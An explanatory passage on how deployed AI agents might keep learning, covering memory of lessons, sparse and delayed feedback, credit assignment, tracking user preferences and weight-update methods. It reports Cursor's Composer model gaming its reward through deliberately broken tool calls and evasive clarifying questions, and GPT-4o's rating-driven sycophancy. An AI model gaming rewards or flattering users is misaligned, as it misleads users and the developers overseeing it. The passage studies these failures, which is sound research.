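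Other designs address particular causes of failure. *LifeMem* (2026) groups runs that share a workflow before writing a lesson, which should reduce misgrouping. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the runs behind it so that the agent can recheck it, though the link does not guarantee that the lesson is right. *REM* (2026) reports that, in tests on coding tasks, complete trajectories did not help agents solve more problems, even when the researchers ensured that the agents received the relevant ones. A structured document written from each run did help, and it cut costs by 17%.

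Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, go further and test each lesson before saving it. Their system, FGSE, writes a lesson as a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check the result. It then applies the lesson temporarily to three groups of cases and saves it only if

G ≥ η, P ≤ δ and D ≤ β

G is the average improvement on cases where the lesson should help. P is the failure rate on cases designed to show that the lesson is too broad, including similar-looking cases outside its condition. D is the average loss on tasks the agent could already do. The Greek letters are limits the designers choose. If a lesson helps but its failures cluster in one kind of case, FGSE narrows the condition and tests it again.

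In an initial diagnostic study, Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and that some harmful lessons could be repaired by narrowing the conditions under which they applied. They report that 3.6% of the lessons the full system saved were harmful.

For the packaging supplier, FGSE would test the lesson on other split orders, on the supplier's single shipments, and on invoices from other suppliers that the assistant had already handled correctly. The vague version would probably fail because it would lead the assistant to question correct invoices. Reusing old cases in this way serves the same purpose for a written lesson as replay did for the two-weight network.

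The test requires a reliable check for each case. The assistant could use past invoices only if someone had established which were correct, and in many offices no one does that until the yearly audit.

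## Can AI systems learn from feedback that is rare, late or noisy?

The audit may be the most reliable feedback the bookkeeping assistant gets, but it is hard to learn from because it comes only once a year, up to twelve months after the entries it covers. It may also miss something the firm cares about, since the accounts can be correct even if the assistant has annoyed suppliers by paying late.

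Feedback can be scarce, delayed or misleading. Collecting more outcomes solves scarcity but doesn't shorten delays. If the feedback measures the wrong thing, collecting more of it makes the learner's estimate more precise but still wrong.

### How little one result reveals

Suppose the assistant closes the year's accounts in 500 steps and learns only whether the result passed. Information theory measures what such a result can reveal in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the chance of passing is p, the result carries on average

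H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and about 0.29 bits for an assistant that passes 95% of the time. Finding one wrong step among 500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The assistant would need at least nine results, and in practice many more, because it can't arrange its work so that each audit rules out half of the remaining steps.

Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose the assistant wants to know which of two closing procedures is better, and one passes 50% of the time and the other 55%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of trials each procedure needs:

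n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference in success rates. The factor of 16 is for a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the rule gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 trials in each group. An assistant that closed one set of books a month would need about 267 years to complete both groups. A difference of 20 percentage points would take about 100 trials in each group.

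### One worker and a fleet

A developer can pool outcomes from many copies of an assistant. If 3,200 firms each used one copy, the comparison would take a month.

Some products already have far more feedback than this. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, and trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Even if only one request in a hundred led someone to accept or reject a suggestion, 3,200 of these choices would arrive in just over a minute.

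Pooling feedback works for lessons that hold across users. Every programmer benefits if Tab learns to suggest code that compiles. But 3,200 assistants can't combine their experience of a packaging supplier that only one firm uses. Khurram Javed, co-founder of the AI company Oak Lab, makes a similar objection in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He says Cursor can update its models because it has large batches of data from many users, while most uses offer a single stream. He adds that someone who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

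### What people do with a single outcome

Human clerks also have a single stream, yet they don't need 1,600 audits. When the auditor reports that an entry from February is wrong, the clerk can find the invoice, see that the freight charge went into the wrong account and work out why. An explanation of one error carries much more information than the word "failed". The clerk also understands cause and effect well enough to check that the totals would have agreed if the charge had gone into the right account. Clerks also learn from accounting rules and colleagues' advice, which draw on outcomes they never saw themselves.

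People can struggle with long delays too. In 1989 the management researcher John Sterman reported an experiment in which teams ran a simulated supply chain for beer. Orders and shipments took simulated weeks to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stayed constant, but the teams' orders swung widely. Their costs averaged about ten times the benchmark Sterman calculated. Participants tended to ignore beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered more. Many then blamed the swings on customers and so drew the wrong lesson. This was a short simulation, but it suggests that an AI system could handle delay badly and still do as well as many people.

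Language models can use explanations and advice, since both are usually text. Several of the training methods described below therefore turn an outcome into a written comment before the model learns from it.

### Which step was responsible?

In a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, defines credit as a difference between two expected results. In simplified form:

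credit = E[R | action taken] − E[R | alternative action]

R is the final result. Both cases must start from the same situation, and the work must continue the same way afterwards. The answer depends on which alternative is used for comparison. For example, posting a freight charge to the wrong account looks like a serious mistake compared with posting it correctly, but may look harmless compared with leaving it out.

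A developer can sometimes directly measure how much an action contributed to a result by restoring a saved copy of the situation, trying both actions many times and comparing the average results. This suits a coding task in a test environment, but not decisions at a real firm, because nobody can restore the firm to an earlier state.

Records of past actions and their results may not show whether the actions helped. Zhang gives a formal example that can be adapted to bookkeeping. Suppose the assistant phones the supplier about half of all invoices, choosing those that look odd in some way that nobody records, and the firm pays every invoice correctly. Perhaps the odd invoices would have gone wrong without a call, and calling about the others would have done no harm. Calling about every invoice rather than none would then raise the share paid correctly by 50 percentage points. Or perhaps the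 odd invoices would have been fine anyway, and calling about the others would have caused errors, so that calling about every invoice would lower the share by 50 points. The log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can show whether phoning helps.

Standard reinforcement learning gives every step in an attempt the same credit instead of working out which steps caused the result. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts a task several times, and the training software compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, every token in the successful attempt gets +0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25, before any rescaling. A good step in a failed attempt is penalised, but over many attempts good steps appear more often in successes, so the errors tend to average out.

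Learning from a single reward at the end of a task becomes less efficient as tasks grow longer. According to Zhang, an answer to a school-level maths problem may run to about 500 tokens, while agents often work through 10 to 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at the third turn makes the task fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

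Researchers are trying several ways to give credit to individual steps:

- **Scoring each step.** A second model estimates how much each step helped. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) derives step scores from final outcomes and checks how reliable they are before using them. It reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five agent benchmarks.
- **Having the model point to the important steps.** In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its own work and cites the turns that mattered most. The training software compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives more weight to the useful ones.
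- **Adding a hint where the mistake happened.** Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the company's coding model, describes an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that turn and records how it changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder.

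The first two methods need many attempts with known outcomes, and the hint needs someone or something that can recognise the mistake. An assistant that closes a firm's books once a month gets few attempts, and a mistake may look like a normal entry until an auditor finds it.

### Cursor's training on real use

Cursor also trains Composer on how customers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

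1. The company releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The advantage over simulated practice is that real users provide the feedback. Jackson and colleagues say a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

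Cursor reports that this training improved Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and the company published them without error margins. Gains this small can be detected only across a fleet of deployed agents. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a difference of two percentage points at a success rate near 50% takes about 10,000 trials of each version.

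Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. In a subtler case, part of the reward came from the model's edits, and Composer learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

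Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because users who want to get work done will object. This holds only if the reward reflects those objections. In the case of the clarifying questions, the reward had been encouraging the problem, and Cursor's own monitoring caught it.

This account comes only from Cursor, and no outside group has checked the figures. It still shows that a company with enough users and quick feedback can turn ordinary use into frequent weight updates. Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours between responses, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge finished work. It says it is still adapting its training to this.

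### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause. Each change had looked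 beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the model. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

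More ratings would not have prevented this, because they would have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers, and the company needed to know whether the answers were good for users. The A/B test had the same weakness, since it also measured what people liked.

Delayed feedback contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A person can rate a reply seconds after reading it, but it may take weeks to find out that the advice was bad. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A firm could make the same mistake if it rewarded its AI bookkeeping assistant for entries that the manager approved quickly. The assistant might learn to write reassuring explanations that discourage the manager from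 checking.

### Learning from the next message

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to build a system that learns from hindsight while people use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's computer. The system takes its training signal from whatever follows each action, such as the user's reply or an error message.

A judge model reads the action and what followed, and votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system then trains the model to respond without the hint roughly as it would have responded with it, much as Cursor does with Composer 2.5. Hints are rarer than votes but contain more information. Training on both worked better than training on either alone.

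In the main experiment, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher each wanted a particular style of response. The researchers counted how many sessions the model needed before its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. When all three users shared one model, training took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two memory systems that saved notes and left the model's weights unchanged. When each user had a separate model, training took 15.0 sessions and both memory systems took 15.1. The advantage of training therefore appeared only when the users shared a model.

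Another language model played all three users, whose satisfaction depended on simple features of the text, such as length or friendly phrases. Real people are less consistent. The feedback also came in the next message, so the experiment tested learning from corrections more than learning from late outcomes.

Wang and colleagues also tested longer tasks, adding the judge's score for each step to the final result. An agent that used tools to solve problems reached an accuracy of 0.25 with both signals and 0.19 with the final result alone. An agent operating a graphical interface reached 0.33 and 0.31, but the researchers measured this on its training tasks. Step scores can therefore speed up learning, but they bring back the risk of misleading feedback, because the model learns partly from a judge's opinion of what should work.

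### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting lets researchers train AI systems on real outcomes that arrive late. The outcomes are usually clear, and nobody has to judge the answers. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day about future events and keeps 500. Each evening, an agent searches the web and estimates the probability of each event. The system saves a record of the agent's work, looks up the outcomes the next evening, adds the rewards to the saved records and updates the agent's weights.

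The reward is −(q − z)², where q is the agent's estimate and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event's true probability is p, the average penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is 0 when the estimate is right. The second part comes from chance and doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. At p = 0.5, even a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.25. Single outcomes are therefore noisy, but over many questions the reward favours honest and accurate estimates.

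Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days and tested the version from each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose, and the models' stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. The models could look up the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find other people's forecasts.

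Even with a one-day delay, an average of 35.65% of questions over five days had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, because the event had moved or the website had not yet published the result. The system discarded these questions. Han and colleagues leave learning from longer delays to future work.

Another approach avoids waiting by training on events that have already happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on recent prediction-market questions and related news headlines, and reports that it matched or surpassed the accuracy of much larger models such as OpenAI's o1. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) limited the model to information from before each event, and its score on a squared-error measure improved by 27%. This approach works where public records show both what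 people knew at the time and what happened next, but a firm's own records may omit the reasons behind its decisions.

Forecasting also makes credit assignment easier than most work does, because each forecast has its own outcome and generally does not affect the event, whereas decisions in a business interact. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, and has to cope with late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. The score measures how well an agent manages when consequences arrive late, but not whether it would run the business better in a second year.

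### Why long delays remain the hardest case

Long delays are the least solved of the three problems. The systems described above succeeded with outcomes that came within a day or with past events whose outcomes were already known, and none learned from something it had done months earlier. Fleets solve the problem of rare feedback for lessons that many users share. Misleading feedback remains a serious problem, including for safety, but developers can sometimes detect and correct it, as Cursor and OpenAI eventually did.

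Even with 3,200 assistants, the first lesson from a yearly audit takes a year to arrive. In that time the tax rules may change, and so may the model. Jackson and colleagues want their training data to come from the current version of Composer, because data from older versions would make training harder. A company that released an update every five hours would go through about 1,750 versions in a year, so an audit could cover decisions made by a model that the company replaced long ago.

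Developers can replace the audit with a quicker signal, such as the manager's approval, but this risks the kind of mistake OpenAI made with ratings. The assistant could also save its reasons with each entry, so that a later model can connect the auditor's explanation to the original decision and write a lesson from it. This would copy what the clerk does, and it would work even if the model had changed since the entry was made. It would still depend on the auditor being able to explain what went wrong.

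## Can AI systems keep up with what a person wants?

The accounts clerk's manager now wants shorter memos, except for those that go to the auditors, who need the detail. This preference is harder to keep track of than a tax rate, partly because the manager may never announce it. The right length also depends on who will read the memo, while a tax rate applies to every invoice in its period. A new rate has a starting date, but the manager may tire of long memos over several weeks. An official table can settle a disagreement about the rate, whereas the manager is the authority on what the manager wants.

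Preference updating therefore involves several abilities. The clerk has to follow preferences the manager states and infer those that show only in behaviour, such as skimming. The clerk also has to apply each preference only where it belongs, which excludes the auditors, and drop it when it no longer holds. An AI system can follow stated preferences well and still fail at the other tasks.

### How much evidence does a change leave?

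For *HorizonBench* (2026), Li, Paranjape and colleagues measured how often life events change everyday preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly rated their preferences on a seven-point scale and named experiences they had planned, along with six preferences each experience might affect. Of the 470 planned experiences that took place, 17.5% moved between two and five of the six ratings by at least three points. An assistant would therefore usually be wrong to expect an event to change what someone wants, but if it never expected a change, it would miss one after about one event in six.

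Suppose the manager has just been promoted, and the assistant starts with a 17.5% chance that the manager now wants short memos. Suppose also that a manager who wants short memos skims 80% of long ones, and a manager who is happy with long memos skims 30%. By Bayes' rule, each skimmed memo multiplies the odds of a change:

new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.3)

The probability rises to 36% after one skimmed memo, 60% after two and 80% after three. If the memos are monthly, the assistant needs three months to become fairly confident. It could ask the manager instead, but that would interrupt them.

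### Four places to keep a preference

The simplest method is a saved profile. A language model works through past conversations in chunks and extracts information about the user. The harness then copies this text into the context of each new session, with an instruction to personalise. Some systems use fixed slots instead of free text. According to Zhu and Wu, the product Memobase overwrites a slot when its value changes and deletes the original messages after processing them. If the slot for memo length holds only one value, "short" replaces "long", and the slot can't also record a different length for the auditors.

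*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing each belief about the user with its evidence, scope and status. The bookkeeping assistant could then record that the manager wants short memos, that this preference applies to internal memos, and that it is still current. The developers report better results than other memory systems on two personalisation tests.

Another method keeps past conversations and searches them when a request arrives. A request for an auditors' memo might bring up last year's version and the manager's comment that it needed more detail. This can preserve the exception even if nobody wrote it down as a rule.

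Some systems keep a summary of the user, which a language model rewrites after every session based on the new conversation. This keeps the summary short, but repeated consolidation tends to remove conditions such as "except for the auditors."

In the last method, the developer trains a small set of additional weights for each user on that person's edits or choices between drafts, while the main model stays fixed. The harness loads these weights whenever that person uses the system. The preference then takes effect without any text in the context, but the manager can't read it or correct it directly, and a monthly memo supplies few training examples.

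The evidence on changing a model's weights is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred responses from models fine-tuned on user preference data to those from models that received user information in the prompt. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, however, training a separate model for each simulated user worked no better than saving notes.

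### Noticing that a preference has lapsed

HorizonBench tests whether models can keep up with preferences that change without an announcement. It contains about six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. The conversations mention the new job, but the user doesn't say at that point that the preference has changed. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

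The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly on 52.8% of the 4,245 questions, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to update their picture of the user. The effect is consistent but small, and explains only part of the low scores, since the models also did badly on preferences that hadn't changed. The test was also harder than ordinary use because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history, which removed about 90% of the candidates. A looser filter raised the average score by 11.9 points.

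A smaller test of newer models gives stronger evidence that they fail to infer changes. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% when given the full conversation history. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

People could usually infer how the preference had changed. Three annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. All three picked it in only 70%. A promotion, for example, doesn't determine how someone wants to receive advice, and a real user might disagree with the answer key.

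Searching past conversations made the results worse. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to at most 42.8% with ten retrieved messages. A word-based search found the conversation about the event that changed the preference in 18.5% of cases, while a random selection of the same size would have included it in 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion doesn't mention memos, so a search for the manager's views on memos is unlikely to find it.

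Most preference tests use simulated people so that researchers know the right answers. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on anonymised records of what real people engaged with, so it comes closer to testing whether a system can infer preferences from behaviour.

### Leaving a preference out

The auditors' memo poses a different problem, because the manager's general preference is still valid but doesn't apply. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one of them. The models either chose from four written replies or wrote their own. These are some of the results:

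| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

When models wrote their own answers, their most common error was to apply the preference in both situations. In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee was at a market with just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

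The scoring of written answers was strict. A language model judged them, and even implicit reliance on the preference counted as using it. The researchers excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, though such an answer might serve a user well. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct pairs only from 17.9% to 26.8%.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the auditors' case by having models write formal messages to tax officials, lenders and other outsiders. The stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. GPT-5.2 used 41.0% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro used 86.5%. One model formatted an account of a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Every model could recall all the preferences, so forgetting was not the cause.

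Here, prompting the models to be selective cut misuse sharply, to 21.5% for GPT-5.2 and 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, while appropriate use fell by less than 4 points. It may be easier for a model to recognise that emojis don't belong in a letter to a tax official than to work out how a lack of credit should affect someone's choice of coffee.

Jang, Jun and Lee offer an explanation in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026). On Yoon and colleagues' test, the open model Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the preferences that didn't apply when it was asked only whether each one applied. When it wrote the message, a judge rated its use of these same preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

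The researchers then measured how strongly models leaned towards using each preference:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

A model tends to apply a preference when its score, s, is above 0. Suppose s averages 3 for preferences that should be applied and −2 for those that shouldn't. If the instruction to write an answer adds 2.5 to every score, the averages become 5.5 and 0.5. The model still ranks the preferences correctly but now tends to apply them all. Jang and colleagues found this kind of shift, and subtracting a constant from the scores reduced misuse while largely preserving appropriate use.

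A harness could use the same finding by asking the model in a separate step which preferences apply, then passing only those to the step that writes the memo. This wouldn't catch every mistake, since on another test Gemma rejected only about three quarters of the preferences that didn't apply.

### Does personal memory make models agree more?

A profile can affect what an assistant says is true as well as how it writes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

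Each model answered the same messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone did not cause the rise. A long conversation about science and coding slightly reduced agreement.

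Jain, Park and colleagues used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

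Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such responses 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a profile extracted from the student's conversations raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. Adding the conversations themselves raised them by only 12, 2 and 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

The two studies measure different behaviour, and neither estimates how often deployed products agree inappropriately. Jain and colleagues also paired the profiles with an instruction to personalise, which may have contributed to the larger effects. Both studies still suggest that a profile can make an assistant less likely to disagree, by an amount that varies greatly between models.

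For the bookkeeping assistant, a note about memo length is probably harmless. A note that the manager is confident and dislikes objections may be harmful if the manager later wants to record next year's expense in this year's accounts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest limiting or excluding profiles when a task calls for correction. The assistant could check the entry without the profile and use the profile only when writing the explanation.

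Changing a model's weights for each user could introduce the same problem if the training data consists of ratings, as happened on a larger scale before the GPT-4o withdrawal. But such data may favour agreement only modestly overall. In three collections of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often when agreement was appropriate.

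### When the assistant shapes the wish

An assistant's predictions can also improve because the manager has adapted to the assistant. Suppose it sends only two-line memos for a year. The manager gets used to them, stops asking about cash flow and approves nearly everything. The assistant's prediction that the manager wants short memos is now more accurate, but the manager knows less about the firm. Researchers have long raised this objection to recommender systems, which may shape people's preferences while appearing only to learn them.

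The reply is that every colleague influences what a manager wants, and people form many of their preferences through experience. An assistant that never updated would also influence the manager by holding them to last year's wishes or the developer's defaults. Some changes an assistant causes are reasonable. In the benchmark *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), simulated users change a preference because of the consequences of the assistant's actions. For example, a manager who let the assistant pay bills without asking might, after a wrong payment, want to approve them first. The assistant should follow the new preference even though its own action led to it.

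There is limited evidence so far that personalisation itself changes people. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot without personalisation, one that used summaries of their earlier sessions, or one that used their answers to a survey. Participants talked to it about relationships on five consecutive days. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, and personalisation made no significant difference to this.

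People whose chatbot used summaries accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a final task, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, but they did not accept more of its impossible ones. The researchers did not correct the first result for the number of comparisons they made, so it may be due to chance. Five days is also too short to show what a year of tailored memos would do.

The reply answers the claim that assistants should not learn preferences at all, but it doesn't show that a person's approval is a good measure of how well the assistant serves them. After a year of seeing only short memos, the manager can't judge whether they are better than full ones. The assistant could occasionally send both and ask which was more useful.

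## How can a deployed model's weights be updated, and what goes wrong?

Notes, skill files and profiles all reach a model through its context window. Training a lesson into the weights means it no longer has to be in the context, but risks catastrophic forgetting. Methods differ in which weights they change and where the training signal comes from.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The simplest method is to fine-tune all the weights to reduce the model's error on the new material. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured the damage this can do in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89%. The model apparently scored only about 0.14 out of 1 before this training,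 so the drop left it close to zero.

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices, and only B and A change. A W with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A might have 131,000 between them. In the same test, LoRA reduced the fall from 89% to 71%.

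LoRA trains few parameters, but every input passes through them. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) that an update for one fact can therefore change how the model handles everything else. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned ones partly because they learn less.

### Mixing in old data, or penalising drift

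Hou and colleagues cite a study in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new text with almost no loss of performance on their original data. The researchers used replay, mixing a small amount of the original data into the new training, and raised the learning rate again when that training began. The study is strong evidence for replay when a developer adds large bodies of text. Replay is less convenient for an assistant that learns every day, because the material to rehearse grows with its experience.

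Another remedy replaces the old data with a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θ\* is the weights before the update, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two-weight network that predicted invoice errors as a + b·x shows how this works. The old invoices all had x = 0, so their predictions depended on a and not at all on b. The penalty therefore applies only to a, and training on the new supplier's invoices minimises

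(a + b − 1)² + ka²

where k is a positive number. The minimum is at a = 0 and b = 1, the same answer that replay gave, but without keeping a single old invoice. In a large network Fᵢ is only an estimate made at the old weights, and it becomes less accurate as the weights move.

Developers can also penalise changes to the model's answers instead of changes to its weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that they often do this when training language models with reinforcement learning.

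### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues proposed sparse memory finetuning, which updates only the small part of the model used most distinctively for the new fact. The method needs a model with a memory layer. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, this layer replaces one feed-forward module with a table of a million slots, each holding a key and a value. For every token, the layer combines the values from the 128 slots whose keys match best, whereas an ordinary feed-forward module uses all of its weights.

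An update works as follows:

1. Before any learning, run 1,000 batches of general text through the model and record which slots each batch uses.
2. Write paraphrases of the new fact, run them through the model as one batch, and count how often the batch uses each slot.
3. Score each slot i as

   score(i) = [c(i) / C] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

   where c(i) is how often the new batch used the slot, C is the batch's total number of lookups, N is the number of general batches, and n(i) is how many of those used the slot.
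4. Choose the 500 slots with the highest scores and take a gradient step that changes only their values.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose a batch about the new tax rate makes 500,000 lookups. Slot A receives 2,000 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 general batches also used it, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.004 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.000004. Slot B receives 1,000 lookups, and only nine general batches used it. Its score is 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.009. The method updates slot B but not slot A, even though the batch used A twice as often.

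With this method, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, and the model learned the trivia at least as well as with full fine-tuning. Part of the advantage came from using plain gradient descent instead of the more elaborate update rule that suited the other methods. Switching to plain gradient descent didn't solve the problem for full fine-tuning or LoRA, which then forgot less but also learned less.

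Lin and colleagues tested the method on facts and acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for those today. They hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, but did not test this.

Goyal and colleagues added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights, so that developers would not have to train a new model from scratch. Replacing three feed-forward modules damaged the model, and it needed general training to recover. It then learned trivia quickly and lost less mathematical ability than under full fine-tuning. A different rule for choosing memory slots helped on one set of facts but caused slightly more forgetting on another. Both experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial products.

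### Training material that the model writes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to list the implications. It then trains a temporary copy on the list using LoRA and tests the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of lists that led to good answers. For a tax notice, a useful list might include the fact that an invoice dated 2 April uses the new rate.

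The 7-billion-weight model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a passage before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on implications the model wrote from the passage raised this to 39.7%. SEAL, which first trains the model to write better implications, raised it to 47.0%. Training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8%, compared with 41.0% for implications the model wrote without the extra training.

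SEAL had no protection against forgetting, and accuracy on earlier passages declined as the researchers applied more updates in sequence. SEAL was also slow, because testing each list meant fine-tuning a copy of the model for 30 to 45 seconds. Its training also needs questions with known answers, which a firm's documents rarely include.

### Distilling a context into the weights

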